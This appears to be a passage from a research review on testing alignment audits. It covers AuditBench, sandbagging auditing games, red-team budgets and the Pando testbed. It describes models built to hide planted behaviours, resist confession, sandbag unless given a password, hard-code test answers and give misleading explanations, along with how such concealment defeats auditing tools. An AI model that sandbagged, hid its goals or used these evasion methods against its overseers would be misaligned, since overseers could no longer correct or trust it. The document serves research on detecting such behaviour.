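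A model that never learned its secret would appear to conceal it very well, so the researchers checked that each model used its secret about as well as the original model did with the secret in its prompt.

The investigator was a smaller language model that knew what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the encoded instruction. Two black-box methods, prefilling and user sampling, revealed the gender and the instruction over 90% of the time. User sampling has the tested model write the user's next message instead of its own. Random guessing would get the gender right half the time, so the result is less impressive for the gender than for the instruction.

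The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations during a refusal may contain little trace of the secret. In an earlier draft, white-box methods looked unrealistically effective on the secret-word models. The researchers traced this to narrow training data, so they added ten times as many unrelated conversations.

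When the investigator asked for the secret word directly, almost every method failed, because training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Prefilling worked noticeably better when the investigator also asked for the word in another language. The effectiveness of prefilling therefore ranged from nearly perfect to nearly useless at the same level of concealment.

Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation might uncover these secrets without special tools. The models can rule out tools that can't get past a simple refusal, but a tool that does well on them may still fail on a model with better defences.

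### AuditBench

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, contains models with stronger defences. It covers 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through synthetic documents about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

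They then trained the models not to confess. To produce the data, one language model tried to make another, which was role-playing PRISM-4 with the behaviour, confess to it. Whenever this worked, a language model rewrote the reply to remove the confession. Half of the models learned by imitating the rewritten replies. The other half trained with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

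Sheshadri and colleagues report that the share of test prompts on which models confessed fell after KTO, from about 9% to about 1% for models trained on conversations and from about 51% to about 2% for models trained on documents.

The investigator was an agent built on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and change the target's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. It audited every model 16 times with each set-up, which comes to 11,648 audits. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if a language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. These were some of the overall results:

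| Investigator's tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and batches of text completions | 58.0% |
| Chat and batches of user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of prefilled replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and any of these three methods without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

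Text completion means giving the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. In the batch versions, another language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs, and running them all made the same methods far more useful.

Averaged across tools, the investigator's success rate was 51.3% on models that learned their behaviour from documents and then imitated rewritten replies, but only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. In the easier group, the five white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For example, the investigator discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits by chatting, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and the best beat it by only 2.1 percentage points.

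A tool can make an investigator worse by wasting its effort. Steering towards honesty often made models claim misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. When it read the summaries of automated test conversations, it questioned the target only about a third as often. A tool may still be worth using if it often finds real evidence, but it finds less in a model with stronger defences.

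The scores also depend on how well the investigator uses the evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to make better use of such tools.

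### What else makes the hard models hard

The easiest and hardest groups also differ in how the researchers planted the behaviours, so the 29-point gap between them doesn't measure concealment alone. A model trained on documents may reproduce their description of the behaviour when asked to continue a piece of text. In these models, the best tool, batches of text completions, found 86.6% of the behaviours after imitation training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger KTO training, a drop of only four points.

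It also made little difference to audits that relied on chat alone. The published averages imply that these succeeded about 37% of the time on models trained by imitation and about 34% on models trained with KTO. That makes sense, because the training suppressed only talk about the behaviour, so an investigator can still notice a model flattering its users even if it never admits to doing so.

Results from white-box tools are the clearest evidence that concealment matters, because they can be compared with the planting method held fixed. On models whose rules were planted by training on documents, these tools beat chat by 6.7 points when the models had learned concealment by imitation, but did 3.5 points worse than chat when they had learned it through KTO.

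Other differences between the groups make even this comparison uncertain. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more often than the original model, but the groups may still have differed in how often they did so. If behaviours are weaker in the hardest group, that weakness explains some of the apparent concealment. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter check to smaller AuditBench models trained on conversations and then with KTO, and kept only the seven that showed their behaviour clearly enough compared with the original.

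After KTO, some models also began generating made-up user messages, because a bug had put a user's message in place of the assistant's reply in about 11% of the training pairs. Sheshadri and colleagues fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses containing a made-up user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. Three of the retrained models kept 95.4% of the original's ability to follow instructions, although their responses sometimes strayed off topic or included made-up facts about PRISM-4.

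Some behaviours are hard to find because they rarely appear. Audits that used only chat found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. They rarely found that a model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, because the model treated everyone else normally. A low average score therefore isn't purely a result of concealment. Rarity doesn't explain the gap between groups, though, since every group contains every behaviour.

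A model that resists questioning may also be easy to identify by how quickly it learns the behaviour it conceals. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned a small random share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, and found that models that already had the behaviour in some situations learned it faster. The method distinguished all seven AuditBench models from the original, even though the examples only resembled the planted behaviours. But the auditor has to suspect the right kind of behaviour in advance, and Kane and colleagues didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

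AuditBench's main results also don't measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and an auditor isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an auditor that could report that a model had no hidden behaviour. When given 50 answers that the untrained Llama model AuditBench is based on gave to direct questions, it reached that conclusion only 8% of the time. With two other prompts, it did so about half the time. When it was wrong, it typically reported that the model was trying to maximise user engagement, a description vague enough to fit almost any chatbot.

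### A game with decoys

A testbed can reveal this kind of error only if it includes models without the planted rule. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute that included such models, which Anthropic's earlier game did not. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. The blue team had to decide which of five models were sandbagging.

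Two of the five models were sandbagging. The red team had trained them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, which let it prove that they could do better. The other three were benign, though two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. The blue team didn't know how many models were sandbagging or how the red team had trained them.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 and could also train the models. To classify a model correctly, it had to give a probability of at least 90% to a sandbagger or at most 50% to a benign model. These were its answers:

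| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a weaker model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on computer-security puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a weak model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

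In the first phase, the blue team classified one model correctly and even described Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed". In the second phase, it classified two correctly, the same number it would have got right by calling every model a sandbagger.

Black-box methods did worst. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model, so its transcripts didn't show that it was hiding its ability. The blue team also looked for prompts that suddenly improved a model's performance, but some benign models improved more than Cedar did. The team even suspected Yew, a copy of the weak model it had received as a trusted reference, to which extra layers that did nothing had been added.

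Linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, were more promising. Probes trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks. But they also gave high readings for Baobab's double negatives, and they failed on Oak. The blue team largely ignored the probes, even though they were its best evidence, because it wasn't sure what they were measuring.

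Training worked best. After repeated training on one correct solution to a task, both sandbaggers recovered their full performance on tasks they had been failing on purpose. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security puzzles, where training raised its score by 35 points in a later test. But training sometimes improved benign models too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it.

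Training on one correct solution is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Developers who only want to know what a model can do may not need to know why it was underperforming. But the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that detection still matters, because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour.

The misdirection seems to have mattered, because the same people did much better with similar methods in an earlier trial game. In that game, the red team made only a token effort, and the benign models had no distracting habits. Using mostly black-box methods, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and didn't wrongly accuse any benign model.

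Neither game provides a detection rate. In the last phase, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99%. In a commentary, Taylor and Bloom see the game's value instead in showing how methods can fail. They add that the investigators were testing a hypothesis they already had, which is a different problem from working out an unknown objective.

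It's also unclear whether these models were harder or easier to catch than real sandbaggers. The red team trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models didn't have to reason about when to underperform, and that reasoning might have made them easier to catch. But passwords may produce a shallow kind of sandbagging that training on a single example can undo. A model with its own reasons to sandbag might resist that training.

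### Setting the adversary's budget

Daniels, Moodley and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (2026) that audits which succeed on ordinary secret-keeping models can give confident wrong answers when the model knows the auditing methods. A confident wrong answer is worse than no answer, because an auditor with no answer knows to keep looking.

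A result like this means little unless the designer states what the adversary was allowed to do. The adversary's budget covers what it knows about the search, what it can change, how often it can test its concealment against the method, and what it has to leave intact. Three of the tests set these limits very differently:

| | Sheshadri and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues | Daniels and colleagues |
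|---|---|---|---|
| Can change | The model's weights | The models' weights and the choice of test tasks | The model's instructions only |
| Feedback | Which attacks draw out a confession | Practice against likely black-box methods, but no training against white-box detectors | 100 trials against the method under test |
| Must keep | The planted behaviour | A gain of at least 10 points with the password | 95% of the model's original use of its secret |

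The designer should base the red team's access on what the real adversary could do and know. An outside evaluator who worries about a dishonest developer should let the red team change the weights and rehearse the audit, because the developer could do both. An evaluator who worries about a scheming model can let the red team know whatever that model might have read about auditing, but should have a good reason before sharing test results that the model would never see.

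It is just as important to specify what the adversary must keep, because the red team could otherwise win by destroying the rule. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained models to withhold some of the security flaws they found in computer code. They required the models' private reasoning, which the blue team couldn't see, to keep identifying those flaws. Otherwise, a failed search might only mean that the models no longer recognized them. Taylor and colleagues also limited how much training could change the decoys. A benign model's score could drop by no more than five points on any task in the game, since a larger drop might itself be hidden underperformance.

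Investigators also need a stated budget. Oak escaped detection in the second phase partly because 80 hours weren't enough to train every model on every task. A test of whether a method can work should allow more time than a test of whether it would work in a two-week audit before a release.

### Why a red team gives only an upper bound

A method's worst-case score, W(m), covers every concealment in the permitted set C, but a red team can try only some of them. If F is the set it tries, the lowest score it finds is

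W_F(m) = min s(m, c), taken over all c in F.

Since F is part of C, W_F(m) is an upper bound on W(m), and further search can only lower that bound or leave it unchanged. If a method recovers at least 60% of rules against everything the red team tries, its true worst-case score could be 60%, or it could be zero because of a concealment that nobody thought of.

Even a long search can miss a weakness. If 1 in 100 permitted concealments would defeat the method and the red team tries 100 at random, it has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding none that work. A red team that learns from its failures should do better, but nobody can measure how much better without knowing what it missed.

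Research on attacks against image classifiers has the same problem. Attackers make small changes to images to make the classifier mislabel them, and researchers measure how many it still labels correctly. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a high score may come from a strong classifier or a weak attack, and that standard tests can't distinguish the two. They combined several attacks and gave them increasingly large budgets. On one kind of change, the combination matched or beat the standard set of attacks on 8 of 13 classifiers with 4,000 queries, and on all 13 with 12,000.

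The ranking also depended on how large the changes could be. For one type of change, 17 classifiers moved at least five places as the permitted size varied. Interpretability methods could also change places as the permitted concealments become stronger, so a designer should test several budgets. If a method's lowest score falls from 70% after 10 trials to 45% after 100 and 44% after 1,000, the red team has probably found most of what it can, though a different red team might find more.

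The upper bound applies to true scores, but a red team has only estimates of them. Suppose ten concealments each leave a method with a true score of 50%, and the red team measures each one with 20 audits. The lowest of the ten results will be about 33% on average, purely by chance. The designer should therefore use new cases to retest the concealment that looked most effective. Daniels and colleagues did this by testing their best result on questions that the red team hadn't used.

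### Whether the red team is too strong

A red team may also find concealments that no real model could find unaided, as Daniels and colleagues acknowledge about their own test. Their red team received a description of the method and could try again after each failure. A misaligned model would have to work out for itself how its auditors might search, and would probably have to mislead them without practice. Real auditors would also ask many questions and use several methods, giving them more chances to notice an inconsistency.

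This objection affects what the upper bound means. Let U be the subset of C that an unaided model could come up with. The worst-case score over U is at least as high as the worst-case score over C. A red team that goes outside U may report a score below the worst case for U, and one that searches badly may report a score above it. Its result is still an upper bound on the worst-case score over C, but it is no longer an upper or lower bound on the worst-case score over U.

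Feedback is sometimes realistic, though. A dishonest developer can rehearse an audit as often as it likes, and an honest one supplies a kind of feedback by retraining after failed audits. Future models may be better at concealment than today's red teams, so we can't assume that U has the same limits as those teams.

A better test for unaided models is to let the red team practice against some methods and then measure the result with others. Finke and colleagues trained their models to resist some methods of drawing out the withheld knowledge, and also tested them with methods that weren't part of the training. The final models resisted most of these too, though Finke and colleagues warn that stronger methods might still succeed. Daniels and colleagues suggest a similar experiment for audits, to see whether a model that has learned to evade some methods can evade unfamiliar ones.

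Holding up against a skilled red team that had feedback is good evidence that a method would also hold up against a less capable model working alone. If the method fails, auditors should stop relying on it against anyone who could practice against the audit beforehand. They would still need a test without feedback to learn whether a scheming model could defeat it on its own.

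## Using one testbed for both purposes

To measure the effect of concealment, a red team can plant each rule both with and without hiding it. Tests of knowledge extraction also need the unhidden models, so a team that builds a careful auditing testbed has already built much of a knowledge-extraction test. But if the team pools the results from hidden and unhidden models, it may recommend the wrong method both to auditors and to people who want to extract knowledge.

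### What the two tests can share

Both tests can use the same rules, the same answer key, the same software for running each tool, and the same procedure for keeping investigators blind. They can also share most of the clean decoys, because false alarms matter to both scientists and auditors.

The two purposes can't use the same mix of models, because scientists need an average-case score over models in which nobody hid anything, while auditors of a possibly scheming model need a worst-case score.

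The red team should also stop at different points for the two purposes. For knowledge extraction, it should stop once the model has learned the rule and passed the realism checks. If it keeps making the rule harder to find, the score no longer predicts how the method will do on ordinary models. For auditing, the red team should keep trying to defeat the method until it has used up its budget.

The two purposes also differ in what counts as success. Suppose a model assesses loan applications, and its decisions depend partly on the applicant's postcode. An auditor who reports that postcodes affect the decision has found the problem, even without knowing which postcodes improve an applicant's chances. A researcher who wants to learn from the model which applicants repay their loans needs the whole rule.

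### How Pando works

The closest example of a shared testbed is Pando, which Zhong and colleagues released in April 2026. Its 720 models make yes-or-no decisions about whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request to an AI system breaks a policy. For each decision, a model receives ten facts, five with two possible values and five numerical. The planted rule is a decision tree that checks between one and four of these facts in turn and then gives an answer.

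The models also differ in how they explain their answers. A third learned to answer only yes or no, and another third learned to add a short, true reason. The rest learned to give the right answer followed by a reason from a different rule that used none of the same facts, so a model that used price to decide might mention colour instead. There are 20 models for each combination of subject, number of facts and type of explanation.

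The investigator sees ten randomly chosen cases with the tested model's answers, plus one tool's output for those cases. One language model writes down a rule, and another uses it to predict the tested model's answers on 90 new cases. The score is the share of predictions that are correct. A baseline investigator gets the same ten answers but no tool, so comparing the two scores shows whether the tool helps. On the models that gave no explanation, an investigator with the logit lens scored about 75%, the same as the baseline.

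Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be the ten cases with their answers, V any explanation the model gives, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

Here I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows everything else. The gain can't be negative, because a predictor can ignore the tool. The upper limit holds because the best predictor always picks the likelier answer, so new information can raise its accuracy by at most the average shift in the probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that shift in terms of I.

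To raise the best possible accuracy by five percentage points, a tool must supply at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of information about each answer (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This is so little that the limit rules out such a gain only when the tool adds almost no information to what the investigator already has. That happens when a model truthfully explains its whole rule, which is why Pando controls the explanations.

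The limit applies to perfect predictors, but real investigators can also improve by making better use of the ten answers they already have. Zhong and colleagues included a simple program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that conflict with the ten answers, and predicts by a vote among the rest. It uses no language model and no information from inside the tested model, but it relies on the fact that the rule is a decision tree.

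### How the ranking reverses

These are the average scores on new cases, most of them accurate to about two points either way:

| Investigator | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Prefilling | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
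| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Vote among random trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Prefilling did best when the explanations were truthful. When they were misleading, it did slightly worse than using no tool. Investigators who used prefilling named facts from the false rule by mistake 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. Relevance patching, a refinement of gradient attribution, doesn't depend on anything the model writes, and its score hardly changed.

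Averaging the last two columns would put relevance patching ahead, at about 79% against 77%. Someone who relied on that average would choose the weaker method for models that explain themselves truthfully. The average also depends on Pando's share of misleading models, which its designers chose and which does not reflect how often real models mislead people.

The vote among random trees makes the case for relevance patching look weaker, because the two practically tied when the explanations were misleading. Scientists and auditors usually don't know what form a rule will take, so they couldn't rely on such a program. Still, its score shows that much of a tool's apparent advantage can come from comparing it with a baseline that makes poor use of the available answers.

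The other tools mostly responded to what the input was about rather than to the planted rule. Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores that tools gave to five facts about cars. Whether a fact was part of the planted rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% for a version of the logit lens. The lens's scores depended much more on which fact was being scored, regardless of the rule. The sparse autoencoders found features for BMWs and vehicle safety, which are active whenever a prompt describes a car. A tool with this fault would mislead both scientists and auditors, since both want to know what affects the output.

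### Predicting decisions and naming conditions

An investigator can identify the right facts and still predict the decisions badly. Zhong and colleagues scored the identification of facts with F1, which is high only if the investigator names most of the relevant facts and few irrelevant ones. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised F1 by almost 17 points, from 61.6% to 78.4%, but raised prediction accuracy by less than five points. With four relevant facts, F1 rose by almost 23 points and accuracy by less than four. A tree that checks four facts contains 15 separate tests, and an investigator who knows that price matters may still not know the price at which the answer changes.

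Wang and colleagues ran the relevance-patching investigator five times on a model that based its decisions on fuel economy, interior and horsepower. The investigator's predictions were right between 47% and 87% of the time, and no run named horsepower. The best run's rule included price, which had no effect on the model. That rule might satisfy someone who only wanted predictions, but it would mislead an auditor about what drives the model's decisions.

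Some of Pando's rules are also simpler than they look. The designers chose the answers at the ends of each tree largely at random, so two branches sometimes lead to the same answer and the test that separates them has no effect. Wang and colleagues checked 80 of the car models and found that a single fact fully predicted the answers for half of the two-fact rules and a tenth of the three-fact rules. Even for the four-fact rules, the best one-fact rule, chosen with hindsight, would have predicted 70.5% of the answers on average. No method in the main results averaged more than 61% on four-fact rules, so investigators could have done better by looking for one predictive fact than reconstructing the whole tree.

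### Whether the unexplained rules resemble scientific knowledge

Pando's unexplained models are a reasonable stand-in for scientific knowledge in one respect. The red team didn't try to hide the rule or control how training stored it. Like a network that predicts protein folding, the models can't produce a description of what they have learned.

The rules themselves are less realistic. Every relevant fact appears in the prompt under its own name, so the investigator only has to pick from a list of ten. Scientists often have to discover that a quantity exists, as with AlphaZero's chess plans, which had no label anywhere. The car rules are also arbitrary. Learning one doesn't help a model predict anything else, so training doesn't reward connecting it with the rest of what the model has learned. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that features in real models may be hidden, spread out or only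 indirectly expressed in the input.

The limit of ten examples doesn't suit science either. A biologist can usually choose the queries to a network and run as many as the computing budget allows. Given enough of a car model's answers, standard decision-tree software would recover the rule without access to the model's internals. Relevance patching led the baseline by about ten points when investigators saw only three examples, and its lead shrank as they saw more. Pando is therefore most informative when examples are scarce, and a scientist should check whether that is true of their own problem.

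### Whether the misleading explanations resemble scheming

A Pando model that gives misleading reasons has learned to attach a false explanation to every answer, regardless of who is asking or what they already believe. A scheming model, by contrast, would mislead people to achieve a goal.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a distinction between kinds of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, because its body looks like a twig. An opossum that plays dead is reacting to a threat by instinct. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false, and would play differently against someone who could see the cards. Only the poker player's bluff is tactical deception, the kind that matters most in a scheming model.

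Changing what the other party believes can distinguish deliberate deception from a trained reflex. If a dog whines at the door to be let out to play, and keeps whining when its owner clearly doubts it, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Someone could try this on a Pando model by telling it that the investigator has already ruled out colour. If it still explained its decision by colour, that would suggest a trained reflex. This seems the likelier result, since nothing in its training rewarded it for changing its explanation to suit what the investigator believes.

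A model trained to make false statements may not be lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to call the sky green might come to believe it, or might produce the words without believing they are false. The researchers examined seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

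How much the red team must show depends on what the test is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that a lie detector will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that it will justify confident claims about what a model believes. For the weak hope, the red team may only need to show that the model misbehaves. For the strong hope, it must also show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. This requirement is partly circular because showing that is itself a kind of lie detection, so the red team can use only lies that are detectable in at least some setting. Pando scores investigators on whether they recover the planted rule, which doesn't depend on what the model believes. Its misleading models can therefore test whether a method withstands false explanations, but they aren't suitable for testing lie detectors.

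Pando's misleading models also hide nothing internally. The red team trained only what they write, and relevance patching did almost as well on them as on the models that gave no explanation. On the scale of concealment levels, they reach active misdirection only against methods that read the model's words. A scheming model that knew about gradient attribution might try to make its internals misleading too. The policy models' rules are random trees like the others, and the tools scored about as well on these models as on the car models. They sound closer to scheming only because their ten facts include how much oversight there is and whether logging is on.

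### Whether failure on an easy test shows that the real problem is hard

Zhong and colleagues argue that negative results on Pando are informative even though it is artificial. If methods struggle in such a favourable setting, they are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing real models, so the results put a lower bound on the real difficulty.

That follows only if Pando is easier in every way that matters, but its training recipe may have made some rules harder to read. When Wang and colleagues used DPO to retrain the car model that decided mainly by brand, investigators using the logit lens predicted 76% of its decisions, up from 56% for the published version. Both versions had to follow the rule at least 95% of the time. The lens therefore did poorly on the published version partly because of how the red team had planted the rule.

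The same problem may have appeared in one of Pando's experiments. Zhong and colleagues retrained car models with added ordinary web text, using rules with one to three facts. The logit lens was 0.3 points behind the baseline without the web text and 4.4 points ahead with it. There were only 60 models of each type, and Zhong and colleagues don't consider the benefit reliable. The models with web text also wrote much worse chat answers in Wang and colleagues' tests, so a designer can't assume that repairing general damage always makes a rule easier to read.

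Activation oracles and steering usually did worse on the models that Szablewski and colleagues trained on altered original data than on models fine-tuned in the standard ways. So if those tools fail on an ordinary fine-tuned model, they may well fail on real models too. The logit lens didn't always follow this pattern, for example with the preference for Italian food.

Investigators in Pando also lack some advantages that real auditors have. They can't choose their questions or ask follow-ups, and many of the models can't hold a normal conversation about their decisions. The lower bound would be more convincing if a method failed on the same rules under several recipes, including ones that do little damage, and with all the access its users would have. Pando gives good reason to doubt that the logit lens and sparse autoencoders would help much on similar models, but it doesn't show that they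 would fail on real ones.

### Targets that nobody built for research

The politically censored Chinese models avoid some of these problems because their developers trained them to suppress information for their own reasons. In March 2026, Casademunt and colleagues published results for two Qwen3 models and then tried the best black-box methods on three much larger models.

They wrote 960 questions, had the larger Qwen3 model answer each one five times, and kept the 100 with the least accurate answers. They used ten of these to tune the methods. To compile the answer key, they had an uncensored model answer each question 20 times, and kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three of the answers and another model confirmed it.

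Across ten answers to each question, the smaller Qwen3 model revealed 26% of these facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about uncensored subjects, it revealed 73%. The training data didn't contain the facts, so the model must already have known them. But fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also helped, as did filling the prompt with unrelated conversations. Some methods may therefore work by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest.

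Some results differed sharply from those on artificial models. User sampling, in which the tested model writes the user's next message, had been among the best methods on models trained to keep a secret. Here it made the answers less honest than using no method. The larger Qwen3 model usually finished the user's message and then wrote another censored reply.

Lie detection results also differed. Casademunt and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether an instruction had asked the model for accurate or false information, using statements unrelated to the censored subjects. The probes classified the smaller model's censored answers almost as well as the model did when asked to judge them. Cooney and colleagues tested a similar probe on 13 models that they had trained to lie, after checking in the models' written reasoning that they knew the truth. The probe did little better than chance.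 The two studies used different models and definitions of a false answer, so they don't show that trained lies are always harder to detect, but they do show that a detector's performance on one kind of model is weak evidence of its performance on the other.

Censored models are a better testbed for auditing than for ordinary knowledge extraction, but they also suit a scientist who wants to learn from a language model that may withhold what it knows. They are a poor testbed for studying scheming because they show no sign of adapting to their auditors. Casademunt and colleagues note that the success of simple methods on these models may mean the censorship is weak.

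Censored models have other limits as a testbed. Investigators can't be blind, because anyone can look up what happened at Tiananmen Square. The models have no uncensored twins to serve as clean decoys. And if a method fails to recover a fact, nobody can be sure that the model ever learned it. These models are therefore most useful as a check on results from planted rules. If a method does well on planted secrets and badly on censored ones, as user sampling did, investigators should find out why before relying on it.

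### The case for separate testbeds

One argument for separate testbeds is that scientists and auditors look for different things. A scientist may be looking for a concept that nobody has named, and an auditor for an objective that a model pursues across many kinds of conversation. A planted rule simple enough for both to use might not represent either target.

Sharing a testbed can also reveal the planted rules to auditors who are supposed to be blind to them. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that human auditing games can't be repeated once the players know the answer. If scientists publish the rules they found in the unhidden models, anyone auditing the hidden versions can look them up. A single leaderboard for both purposes may also lead developers to improve whichever score is easiest to raise.

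The best argument for a shared testbed is that only a shared one can show the effect of concealment. If scientists test a method on one set of rules and auditors test it on another, nobody can tell whether a lower auditing score comes from concealment or from harder rules. A similar problem made AuditBench's easiest and hardest groups difficult to compare.

Sharing rules also lets researchers measure how far an improvement on unhidden rules carries over to hidden ones. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying 78 versions of an investigator, using only car models that gave no explanation. The final version beat relevance patching by two points on those models, but by only 0.8 points on the models with misleading explanations. Both gains could be due to chance. But if a larger gain shrank in this way, auditors would learn that progress on unhidden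 rules was of little help to them.

A shared testbed can't replace specialised ones, because scientists still need networks trained from scratch on scientific data and auditors need models with broad objectives like those in AuditBench. A sensible compromise is to use a common set of rules and models, with separate scores for each purpose and extra tests where the common set is inadequate.

### A worked design

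A team could build such a common set by training one model for each combination of 12 rules, three training recipes and four concealment levels, for a total of 144 models, and then adding 36 clean decoys.

All 12 rules could concern loan applications. In that domain, a model might have learned knowledge, such as which applicants repay, or a bias that its developers don't want. One rule might be to approve a loan if the applicant's debts are below 30% of their income, unless they have moved house in the past year. The application states the debts and the income but not the ratio, so the investigator can't just pick the ratio from a list of stated facts. Half of the rules should use a calculated quantity like this one, and the other half only stated facts. Before training, the team should work out how accurately the best single condition predicts each rule's answers, and replace any rule for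 which that accuracy exceeds about 80%.

The three recipes could be training on example conversations, DPO, and altering the original training data. Example conversations allow comparison with existing testbeds, DPO tends to do less damage, and altering the original data is closest to how a real model might acquire a habit. Altering the original data also requires a base model whose training data are public, such as OLMo.

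The team could use four levels of hiding: none, refusal to confess, active misdirection and method-aware concealment. These leave out resistance to extraction, but the red team can add it at the method-aware level if investigators plan to use prompting.

The team would first plant each rule with each recipe, which gives 36 models, and then make four copies of each. Three copies would get concealment training. The fourth would get the same amount of additional training on ordinary conversations, because otherwise damage from the extra training could look like an effect of concealment. Because the copies are made after the rules are planted, the team would have to rerun the expensive stage with altered data only 12 times, not 48.

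The team then needs to check again that every copy still follows its rule. For AuditBench models, Kane and colleagues required the behaviour to appear in more than half of the relevant cases, and at a rate clearly more than 20 percentage points above the original model's. Only 7 of 13 models passed. If the same share of these 144 passed, about 78 would be left, so the team should plan to retrain the ones that fail. Dropping them would break up the sets of four copies that the comparison needs.

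The decoys learn from the same loan applications, but with the original model's answers. Half get no concealment training. The other half learn to refuse questions about their decisions or to give invented reasons, so that evasiveness alone doesn't reveal a planted rule. The original model may already have tendencies, such as rejecting people with large debts, and an investigator who reports one hasn't made a mistake. A report should count as a false alarm only if changing the condition it names doesn't change the decoy's answers.

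Each purpose would then use different models:

| Purpose | Models with planted rules | Clean decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting knowledge from a trusted model | 36 unhidden | 18 unhidden |
| Auditing for accidental flaws | The same 36 | The same 18 |
| Extracting knowledge from a model that may withhold it | 72 with refusal or misdirection | 18 with concealment training |
| Auditing for scheming | 108 at the three hidden levels | The same 18 with concealment training |

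Scientists would average the method's results over the unhidden models, giving more weight to whichever recipe best matches the models they study. Auditors worried about scheming would look at the level of hiding where the method does worst. They would use the unhidden copies only to measure how much hiding worsened the method's results.

Suppose prefilling finds 27 of the 36 rules when they are unhidden but only 9 at the misdirection level, while relevance patching finds 22 and 20. Scientists should then prefer prefilling, and auditors should prefer relevance patching if misdirection is the worst level for both methods. Because the rules and recipes are the same at both levels, the team can also say that misdirection lowered prefilling's detection rate by 50 percentage points and relevance patching's by about six.

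The red team has to build the method-aware models last, after the investigators have fixed their procedure. With 36 of these models, it can target only one complete procedure. A fair worst-case comparison of five methods would require a separate set of 36 for each, or 180 in all.

A human team must never see the same rule twice, because it would recognise the rule in its hidden form. Three recipes and four levels make 12 combinations, and there are also 12 rules, so each team can investigate 12 models that include every rule once and every combination once. Twelve teams would cover all 144 models. Each team should also get three decoys, without being told how many to expect. If the organisers can recruit only a few teams, automated investigators can audit the remaining models, since they start each audit with no memory of the last. Each automated investigator should audit the same model several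 times, because Wang and colleagues found that the same investigator could report a different rule each time.

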